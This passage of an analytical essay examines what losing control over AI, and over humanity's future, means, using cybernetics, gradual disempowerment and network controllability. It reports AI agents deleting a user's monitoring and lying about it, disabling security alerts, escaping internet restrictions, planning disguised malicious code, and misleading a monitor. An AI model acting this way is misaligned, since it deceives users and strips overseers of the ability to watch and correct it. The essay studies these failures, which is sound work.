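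An agent can also interfere with a monitor directly. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* relays OpenAI's account of two incidents during coding tasks. In one, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed the monitoring from a user's code and then told the user that it hadn't. In the other, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, citing an earlier instruction not to send the team messages. Turchin and colleagues argue that a controlled system affects its controller only through what the controller perceives. This limit protects people very little if an agent can change what they perceive.

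### How far models move before a law takes effect

Governments may regulate AI companies, but they act more slowly than the companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026).

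Pretraining loss gives a rough idea of how much models could improve in that time. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of the company's models on a fixed set of data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

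| | Earlier pace | Pace since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss over 18 months | 0.033 | 0.234 |
| As a multiple of the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.08) | 0.4 | 2.9 |

At the new pace, the loss would fall almost three times as much before the law took effect as it did from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4.

The pace may not last. A LessWrong user in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catching up. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it. But even at half the new pace, the loss would fall about one and a half times as far in 18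 months as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The delay that made a room's temperature swing back and forth meant that the regulator always acted on old readings. Evaluators inside a company would have current readings once they started work, but after an 18-month wait their first correction may come too late to help. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that limits have to be in place within three to nine months, because AI systems might be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027. He favours a Californian plan that would let the state shut down a model in an emergency and cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research done by AI. None of the plan's recommendations is law yet.

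People can also slow the regulated system instead of speeding up the regulator. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and says that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

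Tying progress to monitoring is a clever idea, because slow monitoring would then hold back the models as well. Its weak point is the choice of measurement. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and almost all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit on loss alone would not have limited that progress, which is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements as well.

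### What the official definitions cover

Most definitions of AI loss of control concern this relationship between people and particular AI systems. Chin and colleagues collect several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to AI systems that operate outside human control. RAND's definition refers to human oversight that fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Stix and colleagues (2025) argued that no actionable definition existed and proposed grading cases by their severity and persistence.

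In October 2026 three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, defined a narrower term, "control incident". According to The Vanguard USA's account of their document, a control incident occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to define the agents' task or ensure human oversight.

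Each of these definitions assumes that people have set some limits and have some way to enforce them, so they have some control to lose. Edward Lee's reply that we can't lose control because we never had it therefore has little force here. OpenAI controlled whether the public got GPT-6.1 Astra, and it could have lost that control if, for example, someone had stolen the model.

Cybernetic vocabulary also helps to separate an error from a loss of control. Error-controlled regulation can't work without errors, so an agent that breaks a rule hasn't escaped control if the operator notices and can correct the error. On this reading, a control incident is an error that becomes a loss of control when correction stops working. The two measures that Stix and colleagues chose fit this distinction well. Severity can be read as how far the outcome is from the good set, and persistence as how long anyone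 takes to bring it back.

The Hugging Face hack is harder to classify. For a week OpenAI didn't correct what its agents had done, because it didn't know about it. But if nobody was monitoring those agents closely enough to notice a hack, OpenAI hadn't been regulating them in that respect before the hack either. It had relied on the test environment to contain them, which is more like using a thick wall than a thermostat. So Lee's point does apply on a small scale, since OpenAI couldn't have lost a feedback loop it hadn't built.

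Chin and colleagues object that definitions of this kind concern control of AI, when people care more about control of other things, such as a reliable food supply. They point out that people could lose that control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything. The definitions do leave this out, as the objection fairly says, but that doesn't make them unclear.

### The argument from requisite variety

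Some people think the loop must eventually fail, whatever companies and governments do. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who wrote *On Controllability of AI*, and others use Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that advanced AI is uncontrollable. Roughly, they reason that a controller needs at least as much variety as the system it controls, and that a superhuman AI system could do more different things than people have responses for.

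The first premise is the common misreading of the law. If it were true, no thermostat could regulate a room, because the air has far more states than the thermostat.

Even when disturbances far outnumber responses, people can sometimes arrange for many disturbances to have the same outcome. Suppose an agent can compose a million different messages, and its operator unplugs the network cable. Whichever message the agent composes, it won't get out over the network. The operator needs only one response and doesn't have to read any of the messages.

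An unplugged agent isn't much use, though, so operators need enough information to let good actions through and stop bad ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to a program, and exactly ten contain malicious code. The reviewer needs only two responses to each change, accept and reject. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten changes out of 1,000, so picking out the right ten takes log₂(2.6 × 10²³), or about 78 bits. That is roughly the information in ten typed characters, and any reviewer has enough variety for it. The difficulty is finding out which ten changes are malicious when the agent may be disguising the code, as Mythos 5 planned to do in one of AISI's simulations.

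The argument has more force if the AI system acts as an opponent. A capable agent that keeps trying different ways to finish its task may find a row of Ashby's table to which its operator has no winning reply, even if it has no wish to escape. OpenAI's agent did this when it got through the gap in the internet restrictions. The weather in Ashby's game doesn't search for a row that defeats the furnace. The more things an agent can try, the more likely it is that one of them will work. But whether a gap exists, and how likely the agent is to find it before the operator does, both depend on the particular barriers, and Ashby's inequality can't settle either question.

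People can also amplify their own variety by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, much as Beer's head office relied on its branch managers. A monitor can read millions of lines that no person would have time for, and it has a narrower job than the agent it watches. But it can still be misled. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident involving Mythos 5, in which Anthropic found that one of its own monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The monitor had plenty of possible responses, but it relied partly on the agent's own account of its actions.

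## Whether humanity has had control of its future to lose

A company can lose control of an AI agent because it decided what the agent may do and built a way to enforce that. Nobody does the same for humanity's future today, and much of history suggests that nobody ever did. If so, the third premise of the argument, that humanity does not regulate its future, is true of the past as well as the present.

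### Farming and other changes nobody chose

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, thinks there is a fairly strong sense in which humanity has never controlled its future. Ten thousand years ago, nobody decided that settled farming should replace hunting and gathering, that states should grow more complex, or that slavery and disease should become common. The move to the modern world was hardly more deliberate, and few of the people living through it understood it. He thinks this is because competition and random drift shape long-run change, and no generation can choose what comes later as long as either remains strong.

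Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Applying the definition requires asking how the world would have turned out if the most powerful actors could have chosen its course before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen, because they would have agreed to it. So does competition that somebody sets up on purpose, such as a market or an election.

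Farming is Assadi's main historical example. Farmers got more food from a given area than foragers did, so their populations grew larger, and they tended to win when the two fought over land. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more disease. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity.

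Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose farmers start as 1 per cent of a region's people, and the ratio of farmers to foragers rises by half a per cent a year. After *n* years the ratio is

(1/99) × 1.005ⁿ.

The ratio of farmers to foragers reaches 99 to 1 after about 1,840 years. The formula doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Even if everyone thought farming a miserable life, farmers would still take over as long as they kept farming and their numbers kept growing faster than the foragers'. The process has feedback, since each generation's success affects the size of the next, but nobody compares the result with a goal.

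Assadi describes this history as a plausible interpretation of the evidence. Many families may have taken up farming willingly because it fed them that year, which would weaken the claim that competition forced them into it. Their willingness wouldn't show that anyone chose the overall result, because deciding to plant wheat didn't mean deciding to have kings and tax collectors.

The argument is harder to extend from the Stone Age to the present. Foragers had no way to reach an agreement across a continent, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about whether people with telephones and treaties can. Assadi accepts this, and also that many modern practices survive despite being a competitive disadvantage. His example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer.

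But he suspects that this freedom is temporary. People can keep such practices because they live far above subsistence, and because technology changes too fast for competition to weed out whatever works badly at any one level of technology. If growth eventually reaches a limit while populations keep rising, incomes could fall back to subsistence. If technology also stops changing, competition will have time to weed out those practices. This is a reasonable worry about the very long run, but birth rates have fallen in most countries as they became richer, and the argument depends on that trend reversing.

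### Three ways out of competition

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Without one, states and other groups could coordinate strongly enough to restrain themselves, as they did over the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Foragers on the Andaman Islands had that kind of protection before farming peoples had ships that could reach them.

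Small groups can coordinate well without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one place a day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots, and the fishers themselves caught anyone who cheated.

States find this harder because they can't easily bind themselves. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. Dividing the land 60 to 40 would spare both the fighting. But the land would make the first country stronger, and nothing would stop it from later demanding the rest. Assadi considers several remedies, including money that both sides deposit as a guarantee and robots that they build together to enforce the treaty. Making sure the robots were trustworthy would be very hard. In a 2015 programming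 contest, entrants had to write innocent-looking code for verifying nuclear disarmament that would secretly let a country cheat, and the winner's program did so.

Assadi then turns the three conditions into a calculation. Anyone who thinks an evolutionary future is inevitable without all of them must accept that

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these).

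He gives no estimates of his own. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| | Hopeful | Middling | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| No strong coordination, given that | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No strong defensive advantage, given both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lower bound | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Even the hopeful column gives 6 per cent. To get a bound below 1 per cent with the same number in all three rows, someone would have to be more than 78 per cent confident at every step that the condition will hold. The estimates assume that humanity survives and that AI systems don't seize power first. If there is a 20 per cent chance that either assumption fails, the middling figure falls from 21 to about 17 per cent.

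The product is only a lower bound because the conditions make choice possible without guaranteeing it. A world government might leave competition alone, or it might collapse. Assadi points out that even a government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

The calculation is sound, but it depends heavily on the claim that an evolutionary future is inevitable without these three conditions. Assadi's definition requires such a future to be one that almost nobody would have chosen. Competition sometimes produces things people want, such as cheaper bread, so uncontrolled competition might lead to a future that many people would gladly have chosen. The more likely this is, the lower the bound should be.

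### Technology that changes its makers

Edward Lee describes another obstacle besides competition between states. In *Are We Losing Control?*, he argues that even engineers choose much less than they think. For most of his 40 years of writing software, he believed that his programs were purely the result of his own decisions, a mistake he calls "digital creationism". He now compares this to coming home from the supermarket and regarding the groceries as a personal accomplishment, as if centuries of work on farming, cars and trade had nothing to do with it.

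In Lee's evolutionary view, engineers only supply the mutations, and technology also changes people. Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook, and Lee suggests teenagers may have done more to shape it than software engineers did. The tools engineers use also affect what they think of building. A technology spreads if it is good at getting people to adopt it, whether or not it is good for them.

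Lee argues that privacy laws, which try to protect privacy by changing how companies behave, have mostly produced small print and pop-up windows, because users keep giving their data away even when told what will happen to it. In his view, technology and culture affect each other in a loop, so intervening anywhere in it can change the outcome, and educating the public may work as well as restricting producers. He also thinks breaking up monopolies could make matters worse by speeding up mutation.

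One disappointing set of laws is weak evidence for such a general claim. Governments got rid of leaded petrol and CFCs even though both suited their users. Lee's account fits software better, because software spreads quickly and people can't easily tell how it affects them. The account gives a good reason to expect surprises from new technology, but a weaker reason to think that nobody can correct the results later.

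### Values that drift

Even if people overcame all these obstacles and chose a future, their descendants might want something else. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that human values drift from generation to generation, much like a random walk, with no obvious limit.

Let x(t) be how far average values in generation *t* have moved from today's on some scale, such as deference to authority, and let e(t) be a random shift:

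x(t+1) = x(t) + e(t).

If the typical shift is one unit, the typical distance is 10 units after 100 generations and 100 units after 10,000. It grows with the square root of the number of generations and never levels off. But suppose that human nature pulls values back by a fraction *k* of the distance each time:

x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t) + e(t).

The typical distance then never exceeds 1/√(2k − k²), which is about 2.3 units when *k* is 0.1 and about 7.1 when *k* is 0.01. A heater that corrects a fraction of an error in temperature follows the same rule, though here nobody designed the correction.

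Hanson and his critics disagree mainly about *k*. Hanson thinks culture can already give people a very wide range of values, so he sees no reason to fear new AI systems with new values more than new people with new values, although he grants that AI may speed up the change. Garfinkel replies that human biology creates at least a strong bias towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share it. If he is right, *k* is well above zero for people and could be close to zero for machines. Forethought, a research organisation, sides more with Hanson. It argues that human values will change so much over long periods that alien values are not a drawback unique to letting AI systems take over. This argument holds only if human and AI values would drift by similar amounts, which is what Hanson and Garfinkel disagree about.

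Giving parents complete control over their children's values wouldn't stop values from drifting because, as *the future of values* points out, some parents would still have more children than others. Suppose half of all couples believe in large families and have three children, while the other half have two. Suppose also that every child shares its parents' values exactly and nobody ever changes their mind. After ten generations, 98 per cent of people will believe in large families.

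Garfinkel doubts that drifting values caused most of the big changes in history. When foragers took up farming, for example, they became more accepting of slavery largely because their technology and economy had changed. There are exceptions, such as vegetarianism, which is far more common in India than in southern China even though the climate and crops are fairly similar. Garfinkel accepts that such differences matter and can last for centuries, but thinks technology has mattered more over longer periods. If so, people can't choose the future just by passing on their values.

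### Deliberate changes that lasted

The eradication of smallpox shows that people have shaped their long-term future on purpose at least once. The disease still infected millions of people a year in the 1960s. The World Health Organization (WHO) led a campaign in which health workers searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

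The smallpox eradication campaign had every part of a regulator, with zero cases as its goal, and both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it during the Cold War. Its result is also unusually durable. A central bank has to keep responding to new shocks, but smallpox had no animal host to return from, so health workers could eliminate the disturbance and then stop routine vaccination. Unless someone releases the virus from a laboratory, every later generation will live without smallpox because people in the twentieth century decided to eradicate it.

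The eradication of smallpox shows that humanity has deliberately changed its distant future, but not that it regulates its future as a whole. Almost everyone shared the goal of eradication, and no country gained an advantage over its rivals by keeping the disease. Farming, by contrast, was not a goal that almost everyone shared, and groups that adopted it could gain an advantage over their rivals.

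Constitutions show that a decision can have effects far into the future even when people disagree. John Adams predicted in 1787 that the institutions then being made in America would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and Assadi cites him as evidence that contingent choices can have lasting effects. The United States still has the constitution that its founders drafted that year. But the founders couldn't observe or correct its effects after they died, so they influenced later American history without regulating it. Any regulation since then has come from the people who amended the document and the courts that interpreted it.

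In *On the emergence of history's reins*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024) treat such cases as partial successes. Their list of attempts to shape the world also includes the abolition of slavery, communism, the United Nations and the internet. All of these had important consequences that nobody expected, and their success depended on much more than how much support they had or how competent their backers were. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas name three barriers to choosing the world's long-run course: people don't understand the long-run effects of what they do, they care more about the near future, and they struggle to coordinate. These barriers are "only of degree", because people have some foresight, some concern for the distant future and some ability to work together.

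This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks control of the future is impossible in principle. It is less reassuring about the present, because shaping the future takes all three abilities at once. A generation that foresees a disaster and cares about it may still fail to prevent it if governments can't agree. So people can have a little of each ability and still have almost no control over what matters most.

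Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that some actor or coalition will probably acquire enough of all three, and they call this change the "Choice Transition". Life arose from physics, and culture from life, without anyone foreseeing what would follow. After a Choice Transition, whoever was steering could foresee new forces, such as markets, ideologies or technologies, and decide which to allow, so the change would probably be permanent. It wouldn't require power over everything. Nor would it require a single ruler, since a well-informed democracy might manage it.

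AI could give humanity more control of its future by improving foresight and making agreements easier to negotiate and enforce. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt and others, 2026) proposes tools for this, such as assistants that track how reliable a source is or flag manipulative rhetoric. AI could also have the opposite effect. Today a company can pursue its owners' values as well as profit, partly because its competitors' owners and employees also have consciences. Competitors run by AI systems might lack that restraint, which would make it harder for anyone to pursue goals other than efficiency and growth. Control of the future might also end up with systems that aren't human.

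### What people can lose without ever having had control

Even if humanity has never regulated its future, Garfinkel still shares many of the worries that people express by talking of "losing control". He thinks other words would express these worries more clearly, and he offers three alternatives.

One restatement is that even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. He illustrates this with *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Its characters may have no less influence over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less over their own lives. This restatement works well because it compares people's influence with influence that people have actually had.

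Another is that future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. This needs some care, because anyone who can shape the world may also be able to shape what people want, and people trained to love their confinement would count as satisfied.

Finally, Garfinkel suggests that humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating strongly and then making some decisions permanent. This supports a natural reply to the whole argument, that humanity stands to lose the potential for control, which it can lose without ever having had control. Similarly, a student who fails the medical school entrance exam loses the chance to become a doctor, though she never was one. The argument's second premise, that only what has had control can lose it, may be true of the word "control", but it does not rule out losing the potential for control.

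The size of the loss depends on how likely humanity was to take control in the first place. If a badly handled transition to advanced AI would cut that chance from 30 per cent to 5, humanity stands to lose 25 percentage points, but it can lose no more than 4 if the chance was only ever 4 per cent. The stronger the case that competition will always override human choices, the less the potential for control is worth. Anyone whose argument relies on that potential therefore needs a reason to think that the future will differ from the past, such as Assadi's three conditions or the tools that Cotton-Barratt describes.

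Some people make the stronger claim that AI will inevitably take control of the future, so the transition to AI is humanity's first and last chance to decide who or what has that control. This claim is less likely to be true because it requires that no other chance will ever come. If true, it makes the next few decades far more important than the weaker claim does.

All three restatements also apply if AI systems do exactly what their users ask. Garfinkel compares a missed chance to coordinate over AI with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. The plan failed for political reasons, and better engineering would not have saved it.

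### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe in detail how people could lose influence in this way without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They call an economy, culture or state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they think two things keep these systems roughly aligned today. People influence them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so neglecting people too badly harms the systems as well. A government that ruins its citizens loses taxpayers and soldiers, and a belief that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

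If AI systems do the work more cheaply than people, both kinds of alignment weaken. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's earnings and consumer power to shrink unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

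They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. The table shows the difference with invented numbers, in units of today's money.

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| What people can spend | 70 | 140 | 140 |
| People's share of spending | 70% | 14% | 14% |
| Cost of basic food, housing and energy | 30 | 30 | 150 |

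In the middle column people are twice as rich as today, but most of the economy no longer responds to what they want. In the last column AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy, and people can't afford the basics even though the economy is ten times larger.

People could also lose influence over the state. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes on citizens tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not. In culture, a harmful ideology could keep spreading through AI systems after it had ruined its human followers.

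Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on each part of society to keep the others in check could merely move the problem. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them grow further.

Evidence from oil states gives this argument some support, but it isn't decisive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one after decades of earning a large part of its revenue from it. This suggests that good institutions can last, at least for a while, after a government stops depending on its citizens for money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption, that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. This is a good objection, because people who are losing their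 incomes might vote against data centres, sabotage them, or stop buying the products that pay for them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on such resistance failing. They think it will fail because everyone who gives way gains an immediate advantage over those who hold out.

None of this requires that humanity ever controlled its future. Voting and striking are a limited kind of feedback that lets people correct particular things. The dependence of states and companies on human work was never control, because nobody set it up to reach a goal. It has limited how badly things could go for people, roughly as a thick wall limits how cold a house can get.

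Removing that limit could still matter. In the room with a heater set to 22°C and a cooler set to 18°C, removing the heater lowers the temperature from 20°C to 18°C. The heater never controlled the temperature, because the cooler was always working against it, but it did affect it. In the same way, billions of people who want different things can keep a society habitable without steering it, and the society may change drastically once their wishes stop affecting it. "Losing influence" therefore describes this danger better than "losing control", though Kulveit and colleagues use both terms.

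Whether the loss is a catastrophe depends on whether people could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Temporarily depending on AI systems or delegating decisions to them does not meet that standard. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to notice the problem while people can still act, such as measuring AI systems' share of economic output and of major corporate decisions. These measurements would act as a sensor, but the researchers admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for responding when the readings get worse.

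### Whether anyone should choose the future

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that control of the future would be a disaster. Each generation has some power over later ones because it shapes the world they inherit. If one generation gained the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be subject to that power. Lewis concluded that they would be weaker than their ancestors, however wonderful their machines. He thought that in practice a small group, whom he called the "Conditioners", would hold this power and would decide even what kind of conscience later people had.

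Lewis identifies a difficulty in the phrase "humanity's control of its future", which suggests a single agent controlling itself, although most of the people affected have not yet been born. If people alive now settle the distant future, later generations cannot, and if every generation has an equal say, none of them settles it.

Cotton-Barratt took *The Abolition of Man* seriously while working on the idea of a Choice Transition, but sees the transition as broader than what Lewis feared. It could mean only that people can foresee arms races and similar traps and agree to avoid them, without a ruling minority or any power to design people's characters. In cybernetic terms, the good set could be "later generations can still choose", which is like keeping the thermostat's dial working without deciding where to set it. This answers Lewis's objection in principle, but somebody would have to decide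 which choices are dangerous enough to rule out, and that power could easily grow.

The institutions most able to end competition also carry the greatest risk of abuse. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a totalitarian world government might be much more stable than past totalitarian states. Its subjects would have no freer neighbours to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi therefore urges great caution about promoting world government and suggests that coordination between states may be more promising.

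Even a benevolent pause in competition might not lead to wise decisions. A comment on the essay *decoupling deliberation from competition* points out that today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. If competition kept those standards in use, people who escaped it might gradually stop reasoning well. Garfinkel adds that missing the chance to choose the future is bad only if the people choosing would have done better than competition and drift. Nobody has shown that they would, and it probably depends heavily on who they are.

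## Other definitions of control and proposed replacements

The argument about humanity's future starts from the premise that control is feedback regulation. There is reason to doubt this, because someone who flicks a reliable light switch controls the lamp even with closed eyes, when nothing compares the lamp's state with a goal. If control doesn't require feedback, humanity might control its future without regulating it. Several definitions of control leave feedback out, and some writers would rather drop the word "control".

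### Driving a thing where one wants it

Daniel Dennett's definition in *Elbow Room* (1984) is that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. This definition doesn't mention feedback. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a discussion card for British defence teams that develop AI, infers that a controller needs intentions about a thing and the ability to carry them out. It adds a requirement from Deane Baker, who writes on military ethics, that the controller must also know how to carry them out. For example, a person who doesn't know that a device has an off switch can't use the switch to control the device, though someone who knows about it could.

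Dennett defines control as an ability, and people can have abilities that they aren't using. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has some control of the car's speed even if she never touches the pedal during a lesson. So the third premise, that humanity does not regulate its future, doesn't settle whether humanity *could* drive its future where it wanted. The definition also covers only "normal states", so a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly.

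In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), Dennett uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to show that causing something isn't the same as controlling it. A drone pilot can watch where the drone is heading and correct it, but nobody can correct a stone after throwing it. A light switch passes Dennett's test only because so little can go wrong between the switch and the lamp. But a driver with closed eyes can't keep a car in its lane, because gusts and bends in the road take it off course.

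The first premise is therefore false as a definition, but a weaker version still holds. When unforeseen disturbances continue to occur, a controller can keep driving a thing to a desired state only if it senses the disturbances or their effects and responds. The long-term future will contain many unforeseen disturbances, so the weaker premise supports the argument almost as well.

Biologists also do not always mean negative feedback when they describe control. Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* cites Donald MacKay's 1964 proposal that a control system's input determines the form of the output without supplying all its energy. A finger on a light switch does this. Winning adds that the condition detected must be systematically related to the effect, and counts negative feedback as one of many such relationships.

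Winning also distinguishes closed-ended from open-ended control. A closed-ended controller follows a fixed rule. The eye, for example, reduces its sensitivity roughly in inverse proportion to the background light, across ten orders of magnitude of brightness. An open-ended controller picks whatever response is appropriate *because* it is appropriate. Winning argues that open-ended control can't contribute to a mechanistic explanation. A biologist who said that an enzyme "does whatever is best" for respiration would not have explained respiration. The same criticism applies to anyone who says that humanity will control its future because it will adapt to whatever happens. They haven't explained how humanity would do this until they say who would notice a problem and what those people would then do.

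Applying Dennett's definition to humanity requires deciding what humanity wants. Suppose the front row of a stadium stands up, so the row behind has to stand to see, and soon everyone is standing, though they would all rather sit. If the crowd wants whatever all its members want, it wants to sit, but it can't get everyone to sit while each person acts alone. An announcer who persuaded everyone to sit at the same time would give the crowd an ability it had lacked. The Montreal Protocol did something similar for governments that wanted to protect the ozone layer. So on Dennett's definition, humanity controls the things people can act on together, and wanting the same outcome is not enough to give it control.

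The phrase "normal states" is harder to apply to the future, which happens only once and so has no observed normal range. Control of the future is easy if the range includes only what competition between countries and firms would allow anyway, but nobody has ever come close to it if the range includes every physically possible future.

### Inputs that can reach any state

Engineers have a stricter concept, controllability. A system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any initial state to any final state in a finite time. One input can control several variables. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) gives the example of balancing a stick on the palm, where moving one hand controls both the position and the velocity of the stick's top.

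Suppose two rooms share a single heating dial, which adds the same number of degrees to both each hour. Let *a* and *b* be the rooms' temperatures above the outdoor temperature, *u* the heat added, and α and β the shares of their warmth that the rooms keep from one hour to the next:

a(t+1) = α·a(t) + u(t)
b(t+1) = β·b(t) + u(t).

Both rooms start at the outdoor temperature of 10°C, and the owner wants room A at 20°C and room B at 17°C two hours later. By then the rooms' temperatures differ by (α − β)·u(0), so the owner can create a difference only if the rooms lose heat at different rates.

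| Warmth kept each hour (A, B) | Heat added in first hour | Heat added in second hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | Any amount | Any amount | Both rooms always equal |
| 90%, 50% | 7.5 degrees | 3.25 degrees | 20°C and 17°C |
| 90%, 89% | 300 degrees | −260 degrees | 20°C and 17°C |

Rudolf Kalman's test from the 1960s generalises this. Let the matrix A describe how a system of N variables changes by itself, and let B describe how the inputs enter it. The system is controllable exactly when

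rank [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B] = N,

which means that the matrix has N independent columns. For the rooms the columns are (1, 1), the effect of heat added now, and (α, β), the effect of heat added an hour ago. They are independent unless α equals β.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, asked how many separate inputs real networks would need. In their model, a node that affects two others moves both together, just as the dial moves two perfectly insulated rooms. To count the inputs, they pair nodes along the network's links, so that each node steers at most one other and at most one other steers it. Every node that nothing steers needs its own input. If M is the largest possible number of pairs, the network needs

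max(N − M, 1)

inputs. A chain of four nodes needs one input, while a hub with three followers needs three.

| Network | Nodes | Share that need their own input |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership of US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% |
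| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

Liu and colleagues were surprised to find that gene networks needed about 80 per cent of their nodes driven separately, while several social networks needed very few. One might expect gene networks to need few inputs, because they exist to control cells, and people might be expected to resist control. Liu and colleagues concluded that a few individuals could in principle control a whole social network. In the manufacturing company, one person out of 77 would be enough.

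The claim that one employee could give 76 colleagues any combination of opinions is hard to believe. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) traces the results to the model's default assumption that each node keeps its value forever unless something acts on it. Real molecules break down, animals die and neurons return to their resting activity. If the nodes' values instead change at their own rates, a single input is enough to control almost any network, although it may have to act directly on many nodes.

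Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one input can control everything neither reasonable nor practical, and use it to show that the method tests for the wrong property. It matters more whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable, like the rooms in the table's last row, where the owner can reach the target only by heating both rooms by 300 degrees and then cooling them by 260. Cowan and colleagues concede that the original assumption may be fair for changes much faster than the nodes' own dynamics.

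Other modelling choices also change the answer. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) models activity on the links instead of the nodes, and finds gene regulatory networks particularly easy to control. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) requires only that a controller can steer a network into one of its natural long-term patterns of behaviour, which is closer to Dennett's "normal states". The percentages therefore reflect the models at least as much as the networks, and are poor evidence either that a few people could control a society or that nobody could.

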